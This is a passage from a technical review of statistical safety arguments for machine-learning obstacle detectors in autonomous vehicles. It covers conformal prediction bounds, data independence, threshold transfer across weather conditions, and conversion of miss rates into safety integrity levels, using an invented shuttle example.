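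For that, the shuttle engineers can treat each drive as one unit and pick one encounter at random from it, much as Luo and colleagues took one trajectory from each recorded scene. Dunn and colleagues developed this kind of subsampling and recommend a repeated version when coverage guarantees matter. The engineers then have 50 units, so the lowest average miss rate that split conformal prediction can guarantee with a finite region is 1/51, or about 2%. At 95% confidence, 50 sampled encounters without a miss support a miss-rate bound no lower than 5.8%.

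So these data don't support the claim of 1% with 95% confidence, and the engineers need at least 299 drives. This may take less time than it seems. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, point out that study designers can often choose between many groups with few measurements each and few groups with many. At two obstacles an hour, 50 drives of 20 encounters each take about 500 hours. About 350 one-hour drives would take less time, and roughly 300 of them would include at least one obstacle if obstacles turn up at random.

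Even drives can depend on each other, for instance if engineers recorded them all during the same month of roadworks. The right unit depends on what will be new in service. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) distinguishes earlier work on predicting for a new group from work on predicting for a group that has already supplied data. A shuttle starts a new group each morning when it leaves the depot.

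### Coverage and frequency

To show that data represent the operational domain, engineers usually begin by listing operating conditions. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a University of York method that matches each stage of building a machine-learning component with a part of its safety argument. In its worked example, a stop-sign detector, engineers list six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four levels each, and record in a table which levels appear in each image. The table shows too few images with heavy rain, so the engineers add synthetic ones.

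The six features have 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones, so 999 encounters could not cover them all. A coverage table helps reveal gaps, but a tick in it shows only that a condition is present. The shuttle's bound also depends on how often that condition occurs.

Exchangeability can conflict with other requirements on the data, and the conflict is easy to overlook. The AMLAS example requires an equal number of images for each road sign, and Paterson and colleagues also expect the final verification data to over-represent difficult cases. Both are sensible for training a detector or finding its faults, but both break exchangeability. If half of the shuttle's test encounters took place at dusk, the invented detector would miss about 7.6% of them, although its true miss rate in service is just under 1%. The test would overstate the miss rate, which is the safer error, but only because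 the engineers guessed correctly which condition is hard for the detector. If they had guessed wrong and recorded too little of the hard condition, they would have understated the miss rate.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that a measured failure rate can represent the real one only if all inputs are assumed to be equally likely. He concludes that test inputs should reflect the distribution expected in the domain and must also be capable of revealing failures. One data set is unlikely to do both well. Engineers can keep a random sample for the bound and a separate collection of hard cases for finding faults. Alternatively, they can bound the miss rate in each condition and weight the results by how common the conditions are. They then need evidence for the weights, and weighting cannot account for conditions that nobody recorded, like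 the new ones in which Patel and Jung tried their LiDAR cut-offs.

### Labels, leaks and the installed detector

A wrong label can hide a miss, so label errors call for a stricter pass limit. Kläs and colleagues calculate this limit for a component that recognises stop signs. They want the probability of an unflagged missed sign to be at most 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence, and have 100,000 test images, each containing a stop sign. With perfect labels, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong and every wrong label hides a real miss, the limit drops from 149 to 64. Kläs and colleagues assume this worst case because images that are hard to label also tend to be hard to classify. Engineers can estimate the rate of wrong labels by having several people label the same images, though people who trained together may make the same mistakes.

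Leaks from calibration data into training are harder to spot. If encounters from one drive go into both sets, the detector may have learned to recognise one particular parked van, and its calibration scores will look too good. The engineers should split the data by drive. Choosing detector 3.2 over 3.1 because it did better on the calibration encounters is also a leak. Under AMLAS, the people who collect and manage the verification data work independently of the developers, and the model is tested on those data only after the developers have judged it fit for release.

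Finally, the detector on the shuttle may differ from the one in the laboratory. In the York example, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights at lower precision, so the engineers repeat the verification on that hardware. For a conformal bound, the shuttle engineers can run their calibration recordings through the installed software and compute a new threshold from the resulting scores. They cannot do this for a new camera, because the recordings came from the old one. In the AMLAS example, images may come from a different camera if it has comparable performance and the same resolution. That may be enough for training, but an exact guarantee needs recordings from the shuttle's own camera.

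### Leaving the domain

No bound covers encounters outside the domain. Kläs and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the component always fails there, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything else. If p is the miss rate inside the domain and o is the share of uses outside it, then

overall miss rate ≤ p(1 − o) + o.

Their stop-sign component is for public streets in Germany, and they suppose that 0.05% of uses fall outside that domain, for example because the car has crossed into France. To keep the overall rate at 0.2%, p must now be at most 0.15%. A satellite position check recovers some of this. If trips abroad are half of all departures and the check catches 99% of them, the limit on p rises to about 0.17%. A further check that flags 85 of the roughly 200 missed signs raises it to 0.25%. (With 99.99% confidence, 85 out of 200 supports a detection rate of only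 30%.)

Position checks and clocks are easy to quantify, but learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs are harder. Engineers can measure how often these detectors give false alarms inside the domain, but they have no representative sample from outside it to measure how often the detectors catch unfamiliar inputs. Kläs and colleagues recommend using them as a last line of defence and doubt that they should be included in the calculation. The share o is also usually at least partly an expert's estimate, so the final bound is not purely statistical.

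### The expanded argument

Suppose the shuttle engineers estimate, with invented numbers again, that wrong labels hide misses in at most 0.2% of encounters and that undetected departures from the domain account for at most another 0.1%. To claim 1% overall they must show a rate of 0.7% on the labelled data, which takes 427 drives instead of 299. The argument now looks like this:

- **Claim:** In service, the detector's miss rate per encounter is at most 1%.
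  - **Sub-claim:** Inside the domain, and going by the labels, the miss rate is at most 0.7%, with 95% confidence.
    - **Evidence node:** The calibration scores from 427 drives, with one encounter from each.
    - **Side claim:** The proof applies to these scores, because:
      - the engineers drew the drives at random from the timetable (sampling plan, log of cancelled drives);
      - the drives are independent of one another (spread of dates and routes);
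      - each condition is as common in the data as in service (domain description, coverage table, weather records);
      - nobody trained or tuned the detector on these drives (access log);
      - the installed detector gives the same scores (replay on the shuttle).
  - **Sub-claim:** Wrong labels hide misses in at most 0.2% of encounters (second labelling).
  - **Sub-claim:** Undetected departures account for at most 0.1% of encounters (tests of the checks, expert estimate).

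The 95% confidence applies only to the 0.7% figure. If the other two figures are also uncertain, confidence in the total is lower. The evidence node is still empty because the engineers have recorded only 50 drives.

### Where three existing approaches put the assumptions

AMLAS gives most of these assumptions a place in the development process. The sub-goals of its data argument are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Engineers record assumptions about hardware, software and the inputs expected in service in a deployment log, which they check before installation and monitor afterwards. But none of the four data sub-goals covers independence between samples, and the shuttle's 999 encounters from 50 drives could satisfy them all. The main requirement in the York example is that the detector must correctly locate a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, but frames from a single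 approach to a sign resemble each other even more than encounters on a single drive do.

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, focus on how much confidence each part of an argument deserves. They use "assurance claim points" to mark where the context, the evidence or an inference needs a supporting argument of its own. For the shuttle, doubts about the domain description attach to context, doubts about labels attach to evidence, and the question of whether the proof applies attaches to the inference.

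They also grade uncertainty on a four-level scale. Level 1 is randomness in the world, level 2 is statistical confidence, level 3 is how complete the evidence is, and level 4 is whether anyone understands the situation well enough to judge. The shuttle's 95% deals only with level 2. Burton and Herd warn that such a figure assumes independent, identically distributed inputs, and that engineers may be unable to demonstrate this, which undermines the figure however narrow the interval. Some other methods put numbers on belief in the assumptions, but Burton and Herd mostly suggest making the task simpler. For example, they propose requiring a pedestrian detector to detect every obstacle, human or not, so that nobody has to define a pedestrian.

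Uncertainty wrappers, proposed by Kläs and Sembach (2019), do part of the checking while the system is running. In the design described in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022), software around the model measures factors such as rain or a dirty lens, and a decision tree uses them to group inputs that have a similar chance of error. Each group has an upper bound on its error rate, calculated at a chosen confidence level from representative data that was not used to build the tree. A separate scope model uses facts such as the vehicle's position to estimate the probability that the model is being used outside its intended domain, and the wrapper combines the two estimates.

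A wrapper on the shuttle would thus give a higher uncertainty at dusk, and the share of dusk encounters in the calibration set would matter less. Engineers can use a wrapper, which gives the probability that a single answer is wrong, together with conformal prediction, which gives a region. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, found that combining the two produced prediction sets that adapted better to the situation than those of either method alone.

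Wrappers do not remove the need to count independent units. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), by the same group, applied them to models that identify cell types in blood samples. The calibration set held 2,294,156 cell measurements from 33 blood samples, one per donor, and the bounds used a 99% confidence level. The researchers kept each donor's cells within one data set, but their rule for discarding small groups counted cells, not donors. Even if the model failed badly on none of the 33 samples, the upper bound on its rate of such failures in new patients would be about 13% at that confidence level. Every donor was also healthy, although one purpose of the test is to diagnose immune disorders. The study had no scope model, because all its samples came from the intended scope.

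## Testing whether a bound holds in other operating conditions

The shuttle engineers' claim covers dry weather, but the operator will eventually want to run the shuttle in rain. The engineers then need to know whether the threshold they calibrated on dry days still keeps the miss rate at or below 1%. The proof does not guarantee this, because rainy encounters are not exchangeable with dry ones, so the engineers have to test the threshold on data collected in rain.

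In October 2026 Patel and Jung published a test for what they call a transfer, in which engineers select a threshold in one condition and use it unchanged in another.

### Three outcomes of a transfer

Engineers run the detector in the new condition with the old threshold and compute a confidence interval [L, U] for its error rate there. They compare the interval with the limit α:

- The limit is **applicable** in the new condition if U ≤ α.
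- It is **not applicable** if L > α.
- Its applicability is **not determined** if L ≤ α < U.

If the interval has confidence level 1 − δ, with δ split equally between its two ends, the chance of wrongly concluding "applicable" or "not applicable" is at most δ/2.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shuttle engineers record 60 drives in rain, take one encounter from each, and set δ to 5%. If they see no misses, U is about 6%, so the result is not determined. If they see three misses, L is just above 1%, so the result is not applicable. They would need at least 368 drives without a miss for the result to be applicable, because it takes much more data to show that a threshold works than to show that it fails.

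### The LiDAR experiment

Patel and Jung applied the test to detectors that find cars in LiDAR data. Each detector combined four networks of a common design for this task, PointPillars, trained from different random starting points. The researchers measured uncertainty in two ways. One measure rises when the networks disagree about a car's position and size, and the other rises when they are less confident that a car is there. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty is above the threshold and passes the rest to the motion planner.

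Patel and Jung wanted to limit the false acceptance proportion, which is the share of accepted detections in each frame that are wrong, averaged over frames. A frame with no accepted detections counts as zero, so a system that rejected everything would have a perfect score. The measure covers detections of cars that are not there or are badly placed, but not missed obstacles, which the shuttle's miss rate covers. Patel and Jung therefore say that a safety argument needs a separate target for missed objects.

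One study used Learn then Test to select thresholds on two public datasets of recorded driving, KITTI and nuScenes. It then transferred the thresholds between near and far distances, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets, each with its own detector. The target limits were 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and the study added limits of 5% and 10% for exploration.

Counting each frame as an independent unit gave a result of either "applicable" or "not applicable" in 168 of 240 cases. At the 1% limit, only the transfer from nuScenes to KITTI with the disagreement measure failed on all five random splits of the data. Some changes of distance failed on some splits, but no change of weather failed on any. At the 10% limit, transfers into far distance and into rain failed on at least four of the five splits for at least one of the uncertainty measures.

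But consecutive annotated nuScenes frames are half a second apart and show the same cars from nearly the same position. When Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead of frames, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were determined, all applicable and at the 10% limit. In each condition, a 1% limit requires at least 299 sequences to select a threshold and another 368 to test it. Their subset of nuScenes has 150 sequences, 24 of them in daylight rain, and their subset of KITTI has 45.

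A safety case should use the count by sequence because frames within a sequence are not independent, just as the shuttle's 50 drives do not provide 999 independent encounters. The frame-level failures are still good reason to suspect that the bound does not hold at far distances or in rain, but the stated error probability does not apply to them.

Even the successes were expensive. At the 1% limit, the transferred thresholds with an applicable outcome accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds selected in the new condition itself did little better, with a median of at most 33%, so most of this loss probably comes from the strict limit and the detectors, not from the transfer. (The nuScenes networks had only about half of the usual training, and their combined detections matched only 40% of the annotated cars before any threshold.)

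### Why the usual score did not reveal the problem in rain

Researchers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. From clear weather to rain, the AUROC of the confidence-based measure improved slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. But with a threshold selected for the 10% limit, the false acceptance proportion rose from 0.09 to 0.17.

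A short calculation explains most of this. Let w be the share of all detections that are wrong, and suppose the threshold accepts a fraction a of the wrong detections and a fraction r of the correct ones. Among all accepted detections, the share of wrong ones is

wa / (wa + (1 − w)r).

AUROC depends on how a and r vary with the threshold, but not on w. In rain, a and r hardly changed, but w rose from 33% to 42%. If a/r is 0.28, the formula gives 12% in clear weather and 17% in rain, the same shares that Patel and Jung measured. The false acceptance proportion rose more because it gives every frame equal weight and the wrong detections were spread differently over the frames. Rain may not have been the cause, since the rain scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic.

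The transfer from nuScenes to KITTI is a more extreme case. The disagreement measure separated wrong from correct detections much better on KITTI (AUROC 0.905 against 0.749), but its values were lower overall. So at the 10% limit, the threshold set on nuScenes accepted about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%. A steady AUROC is therefore not evidence that a threshold still works.

### How the mix of conditions changes the overall rate

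An overall error rate can also change when the detector performs exactly as before in every condition. If condition c makes up a share π_c of encounters and has miss rate p_c, then

overall miss rate = Σ π_c p_c.

With the shuttle's invented miss rates of 15% at dusk and 0.26% at other times, the movement of sunset through the timetable during the year might give these totals:

| Share of encounters at dusk (invented) | Overall miss rate | Average time between misses |
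|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 90 hours |
| 5% | 1.0% | 50 hours |
| 10% | 1.7% | 29 hours |
| 20% | 3.2% | 16 hours |

Each additional percentage point of encounters that happen at dusk adds about 0.15 percentage points to the miss rate. The 1% claim holds only if dusk encounters make up no more than about 5% of the total, so engineers who recorded their data in one season have almost no margin for a higher share of dusk encounters in another.

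A change in the mix of conditions can also hide a decline in the detector's performance. Suppose the detector gets worse in both conditions, missing 20% at dusk and 0.4% otherwise, while dusk falls to 2% of encounters. The overall miss rate still drops from 1% to 0.8%, so engineers who watched only the total would think the detector had improved.

### Separate estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, a paper from August 2026, built an assessment method around this weighted sum. They divide the operational domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate of the component's success rate in each. If a situation has r successes and s failures, the estimate is

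(r + aW)/(r + s + W),

where a is the success rate assumed before seeing any data and W, usually 2, is how many observations that assumption is worth. They report W/(r + s + W) alongside it as the remaining uncertainty. When the system is unsure which situation it is in, it divides an observation between them, for instance 0.8 of a failure to rain and 0.2 to dry weather. The method then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs.

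In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 operating cycles, the estimates converged on the true rates but remained more uncertain for rare situations. This was an easy test because the simulated failures followed the method's assumptions and the situation was always known.

The researchers also tested the method on a camera detector, using the BDD100K collection of driving images. Overall, the detector found 65.3% of the people. The estimate was 65.0% for clear days, 58.1% for rainy nights, and 25% for fog at dawn or dusk, where the detector found 5 of only 22 people. The weighted total was also 65.3%, as expected when the weights come from the same images, but its reported uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled estimate.

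Herd and colleagues treat the fog result mainly as a reason to collect more data. It is stronger than that. If the 22 people were independent cases, the exact binomial bound would put the detection rate in fog below about 42% with 95% confidence, which is far below the overall rate. (They may not be independent, since several people can appear in one image.)

The method is more useful for finding weak conditions and deciding where to record next than for showing that a bound holds. The data included only one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, yet the method estimates a 33% success rate for that situation, all of it from the prior. Each new factor also multiplies the number of situations, so most of them would have very little data in a realistic domain.

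### Calibrating in each condition

When a bound fails to hold in a new condition, the most direct remedy is to set a new threshold using data recorded in that condition. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured the downsides of doing this for a camera detector. They used conformal risk control to keep the expected share of missed objects per image at or below 20%, choosing a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather.

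On DAWN, a set of traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a detector with a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, it missed 18.8–19.4% in each and produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, a detector with a threshold set on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought the miss rate back within the 20% bound, but the detector was useless at night because it produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, more than a vehicle could brake for.

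Separate thresholds also require the vehicle to identify its current condition, and the researchers' attempts to recognise the weather from camera images alone did not isolate fog. For the shuttle, suppose a rain sensor fails to detect rain in 2% of rainy encounters, and the shuttle then uses the dry threshold, which misses 5% of obstacles in rain (both figures are invented). To keep the overall miss rate in rain at 1%, the rain threshold must miss no more than about 0.92% of obstacles.

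### One threshold for every condition

Engineers can avoid the sensor by using a single threshold that passes in every condition. The weighted sum of the miss rates can never exceed the largest of them, so

Σ π_c p_c ≤ max p_c,

and the limit then holds for any mix of the tested conditions. It still requires that rain in service resembles the rain in the recordings.

Patel and Jung divide the error probability δ by the number of conditions when they select a common threshold. The shuttle engineers can use the full δ in each condition if they compute a threshold for each one and install the largest, because widening a region never causes a miss. If the installed threshold is too small for any condition, it is too small for the one that needs the widest regions. The threshold computed in that condition is no larger, so it must also be too small, which has probability at most δ. The engineers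 therefore need at least 299 drives in each condition, however many conditions there are.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) compared ordinary conformal prediction with a single worst-case threshold shared by all domains, using test sets that mixed 26 domains in varying proportions. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below its target coverage on some mixes. The worst-case threshold met the target on all of them, but its coverage was far above the target. A shuttle using such a threshold would leave as much room around a parked van on a dry afternoon as it does in a storm.

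### Reweighting the old data

If only the mix has changed, the engineers may not need new labelled data. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight w(x), which is how likely its input x is in the new condition divided by how likely it was in the old one. The threshold becomes the smallest score q for which

(sum of the weights of cases with score ≤ q) / (sum of all weights + w(new input)) ≥ 1 − α.

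With the correct weights, the average coverage guarantee holds again. In an experiment on aircraft wing noise, the researchers shifted the inputs and repeated the procedure 5,000 times. With a 90% target, ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of cases and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. Using weights estimated from unlabelled data gave 91.0% coverage.

When the mix of conditions changes, each encounter's weight is its condition's new share of encounters divided by its old share. If dusk encounters rise from 5% to 10% of the shuttle's total, each dusk encounter gets a weight of 2 and every other encounter gets 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95.

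Weighting the calibration cases reduces the effective sample size. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) studied the coverage of the predictor actually built and showed that a calibration set of m cases is worth roughly m/v̄ cases, where v̄ is the average weight over the most heavily weighted share α of the new population. For the shuttle, α is 1% and dusk makes up 10% of the new population, so the most heavily weighted 1% is all dusk, v̄ is 2, and the data are worth half as much. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives a loss of only about 5%, which is too optimistic for a claim about rare misses.

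Pournaderi gives an example in which the adjustment is smaller. A subgroup makes up 0.05% of the old data and 1% of the new population, so its weight is about 21. With a 5% miss rate, v̄ is only 5.2, because most of the top 5% has a weight near 1. But with a 1% miss rate, v̄ would be the full 21. Safety claims tend to involve small miss rates, so they will often need the larger adjustment.

Reweighting also assumes that the relation between input and answer has not changed. For example, dusk encounters in winter must be as difficult as those in the recordings. Reweighting also cannot help with rain if the engineers recorded only in dry weather.

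### Bounding the lost coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, avoid assumptions about the kind of change. They use the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to any one event. If the engineers choose a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, then

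loss of coverage ≤ Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i),

where d_i is the distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. For independent cases, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two cases. Engineers who expect gradual drift can give old cases less weight. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) builds on the same bound to control general losses.

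The bound is loose. When dusk's share rises from 5% to 10% and nothing else changes, the shuttle's true miss rate is 1.7%. The two distributions are 5 percentage points apart, and with equal weights the formula allows a loss of up to 9.7 points of coverage, for a miss rate of up to 10.7%. A simpler argument gives a limit of 6%. Once the threshold is fixed, a miss depends only on the new encounter, so its probability can rise by at most 5 points.

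Camera images in dry weather and rain differ so much that the distance between them is close to 1, so the bound allows any miss rate. Barber and colleagues have a tighter version that compares only the scores, but estimating that distance takes labelled data from the rain, which the engineers could instead use to calibrate a new threshold. Taylor and colleagues observe that the distance is unknown in practice. The bound explains why a small change in conditions reduces coverage only slightly, but it can rarely support a claimed miss rate like 1%.

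### When a transfer fails or stays undetermined

If the dry threshold fails in rain, the shuttle engineers can calibrate a new one and add a rain sensor, or set one threshold for both conditions and accept wider regions on dry days. Either way, they need several hundred rainy drives. If the wider regions would stop the shuttle too often, Patel and Jung suggest measures such as combining the detector with another sensor or changing how the vehicle plans its path. The manufacturer can also exclude rain from the operational domain, but the shuttle must then detect rain that begins mid-trip and have somewhere safe to stop.

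Letting the detector abstain when it is uncertain is only a partial solution. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025) set one threshold for coverage and another for abstaining, and tested them under simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur. As conditions got worse, the abstention rate rose from 13.5% to 63.4%. They aimed for 90% coverage, but for LiDAR they report only that coverage stayed above 84.5%.

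When the result is not determined, Patel and Jung recommend treating the condition as unverified and recording more independent units. The shuttle therefore stays out of the rain, just as it would after a failure. The engineers can deliberately choose rainy days, since the new claim is only about rain, but they should fix the number of extra drives in advance. If they cannot collect 368 drives, they can ask the people who set the 1% limit for a looser one in rain. The rest of the vehicle would then have to compensate for the looser limit, perhaps with a lower speed.

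## Comparing coverage and confidence levels with safety integrity targets

The shuttle's claim contains two percentages, a miss rate of 1% per encounter and a confidence level of 95%. Safety standards usually state their targets as failure rates per hour, and the shuttle's own target for collisions is one in a million per hour. The engineers have to convert the 1% to an hourly rate before comparing it with the target, and they cannot convert the 95% to a failure rate.

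### The numbers in the standards

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions, such as shutting down a reactor that overheats. SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level's target is a probability of dangerous failure per demand if the function has to act no more than once a year, and a frequency of dangerous failure per hour if it has to act more often or works continuously.

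| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, explains this factor as roughly the number of hours in a year, so the columns agree for a function that acts once a year.

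A 1% miss rate looks as if it belongs between SIL 1 and SIL 2. But the shuttle meets two obstacles an hour, so the per-demand column does not apply to it. That column may not even measure wrong answers. According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, it concerns unavailability, meaning the share of time in which the function cannot respond. Software that promptly gives a wrong answer is available the whole time. (This reading is debatable, since the standard's notes also count failures that a demand itself causes.)

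ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, has its own levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D. Engineers assign one by grading how badly a malfunction could injure someone, how common the situation is, and how easily the people involved could control it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the grading table. Only the worst grade on all three gives ASIL D, and half of the 36 combinations get no ASIL, only ordinary quality management. None of the three grades is a failure rate. The standard separately sets target rates for random hardware failures of below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL C and, as a recommendation, for ASIL B.

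In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition must have an average probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. European certification guidance derives this limit from the accident record. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the resulting rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour equally among them.

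### Why software levels prescribe rigour

Engineers can estimate how often hardware parts wear out or break from large numbers of identical parts. A design fault is present in every copy from the start, so IEC 61508 treats all software failures as "systematic". Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, points out that the standard sets no explicit numerical requirement for software. Its numerical targets apply to whole safety functions and concern random failures. For software, the safety integrity level determines which development methods the standard recommends. Aviation similarly uses a probability for the failure condition and a software level that sets the rigour of development.

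Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find it odd that a safety function has a required failure rate and its software inherits the function's safety integrity level, but nobody has to show that the software achieves that rate. They argue that such a demonstration should be routine, and know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately made one to an assessor. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, complains that standards derive the levels differently and that none explains the concept satisfactorily.

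A development team could follow every method for ASIL D and still produce a detector that misses 1% of obstacles. Conversely, a feature with no ASIL can still be dangerous. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a hands-off driving feature that might switch itself on in the wrong place. It got no ASIL because the driver remained responsible for the vehicle, but their separate analysis of hazards without any malfunction found that it could lead to severe injuries.

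Rigour also works best when developers can fix every fault they find. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) consider this the most significant constraint in applying ISO 26262 to automated driving. Their paper, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describes the method behind BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system and gives the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most one metre. Every current detector will sometimes fail to meet that requirement, so the safety argument has to include some measured failure rate.

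### From a prediction to an hour

The conversion has two steps. As an invented example, suppose the shuttle's detector processes ten images a second, each obstacle appears in 30 images, and the engineers know only the miss rate per image, p = 1%.

The failure rate per demand, here an encounter with an obstacle, depends on what the shuttle does with the 30 images. If it brakes as soon as any image shows the obstacle, it fails only when all 30 miss. If misses were independent, the probability of this would be 0.01³⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. That figure is not credible, because a detector that misses a dark coat in one image will probably miss it in the next. Without assuming independence, the upper bound is still 1%, the same as for a single image. If one missed image can make the shuttle lose track of the obstacle, the upper bound is 30 × 1%, or 30%.

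The engineers avoided this step by calibrating on whole encounters. A supplier's figure per image would need it.

**From a demand to an hour.** Multiply by the number of demands per hour, d:

failures per hour = d × (failure probability per demand).

For the shuttle this is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 misses per hour. If every miss counted as a dangerous failure, this rate would be 2,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1 and 20,000 times the shuttle's hazard target. Most misses probably do not cause a collision, but the engineers have to show how many do.

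Converting a miss rate per obstacle to a rate per hour doesn't change the confidence level if the number of obstacles per hour is known. If the miss rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence and the shuttle meets exactly two obstacles an hour, there are at most 0.02 misses per hour with 95% confidence. If "at most two an hour" is itself an estimate with 95% confidence, both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence.

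The same data can also support many pairs of bound and confidence level. From 299 independent encounters without a miss, the engineers could claim a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, 1.5% with 99% confidence, or 0.23% with 50% confidence. All three claims describe the same detector, so a reviewer learns very little if the supplier quotes only the 0.23% figure without its confidence level.

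### Why 95% coverage is not 95% of the way

Integrity levels differ by factors of ten in the failure rate, so what matters is how small the miss rate is. At two obstacles an hour, and again counting every miss as dangerous, the shuttle would need the following coverage:

| Coverage per encounter | Misses per hour | Average time between misses | Corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1 | 10 hours | No level |
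| 99% | 0.02 | 50 hours | No level |
| 99.9995% | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours | Upper limit of SIL 1 |
| 99.99995% | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours | Shuttle's hazard target |
| 99.9999995% | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours | Upper limit of SIL 4 |

A detector with 95% coverage has to reduce its misses by a factor of 10,000 to reach even the upper limit of SIL 1. On a logarithmic scale, it is about a quarter of the way from missing everything to meeting that limit.

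A 95% confidence level does not correspond to a safety integrity level either. Raising it to 99% takes about 50% more data but does not change how many obstacles the detector misses.

### How much data each level takes

A conformal threshold at miss rate α is finite only if there are at least 1/α − 1 calibration units. For the shuttle's hazard target, α must be 5 × 10⁻⁷, which requires about two million independent encounters, or two million drives at one encounter per drive. That many encounters would support only the average guarantee, while a claim with 95% confidence about the detector actually built requires about six million encounters.

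Counting hours gives much the same result. The hourly version of the zero-failure formula is

t ≥ −ln(1 − confidence level) / λ,

where λ is the failure rate to support and t is the operating time without a failure. At 95% confidence, this is about 3/λ. Supporting a rate of one in a hundred million per hour therefore takes about 300 million failure-free hours, or 34,000 years for a single vehicle.

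In Annex D of part 7 of the standard, IEC (2000) gives a table of the failure-free experience that pre-developed software, such as an existing operating system, needs to qualify for each level:

| Level | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million |
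| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

These figures use the strict end of each band. Ladkin and Littlewood use the lenient end, so their figures are a tenth as large, and by their reckoning 300 million hours is enough for SIL 4. One reason to use the strict end, suggested by Analog Devices, is that a component may warrant only a tenth of the whole safety function's failure budget.

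The shuttle's 299 drives almost match the 300 demands for SIL 1 because both numbers come from the same arithmetic. This does not show that the detector meets SIL 1. The shuttle encounters two obstacles an hour, so the columns for hours of operation apply instead.

The required confidence also varies between standards. According to Analog Devices, ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence when a manufacturer argues from a component's service history. At that level, supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 12 million failure-free hours, compared with 30 million at 95%. At 95% confidence, 12 million failure-free hours would only support a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

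The figures for demands in Annex D also hold only if the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in service, the runs are independent, and the testers detect every failure. The shuttle engineers already have to support sub-claims much like these. A post on a system-safety mailing list, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, describes almost universal agreement that Annex D is not enough, but a lot of disagreement about what to add.

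### The objection that nobody can test for long enough

The usual references for this objection are Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993). Ladkin and Littlewood cite both in concluding that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough to establish software integrity, and they see significant obstacles to relying on tests alone at SIL 2 and above.

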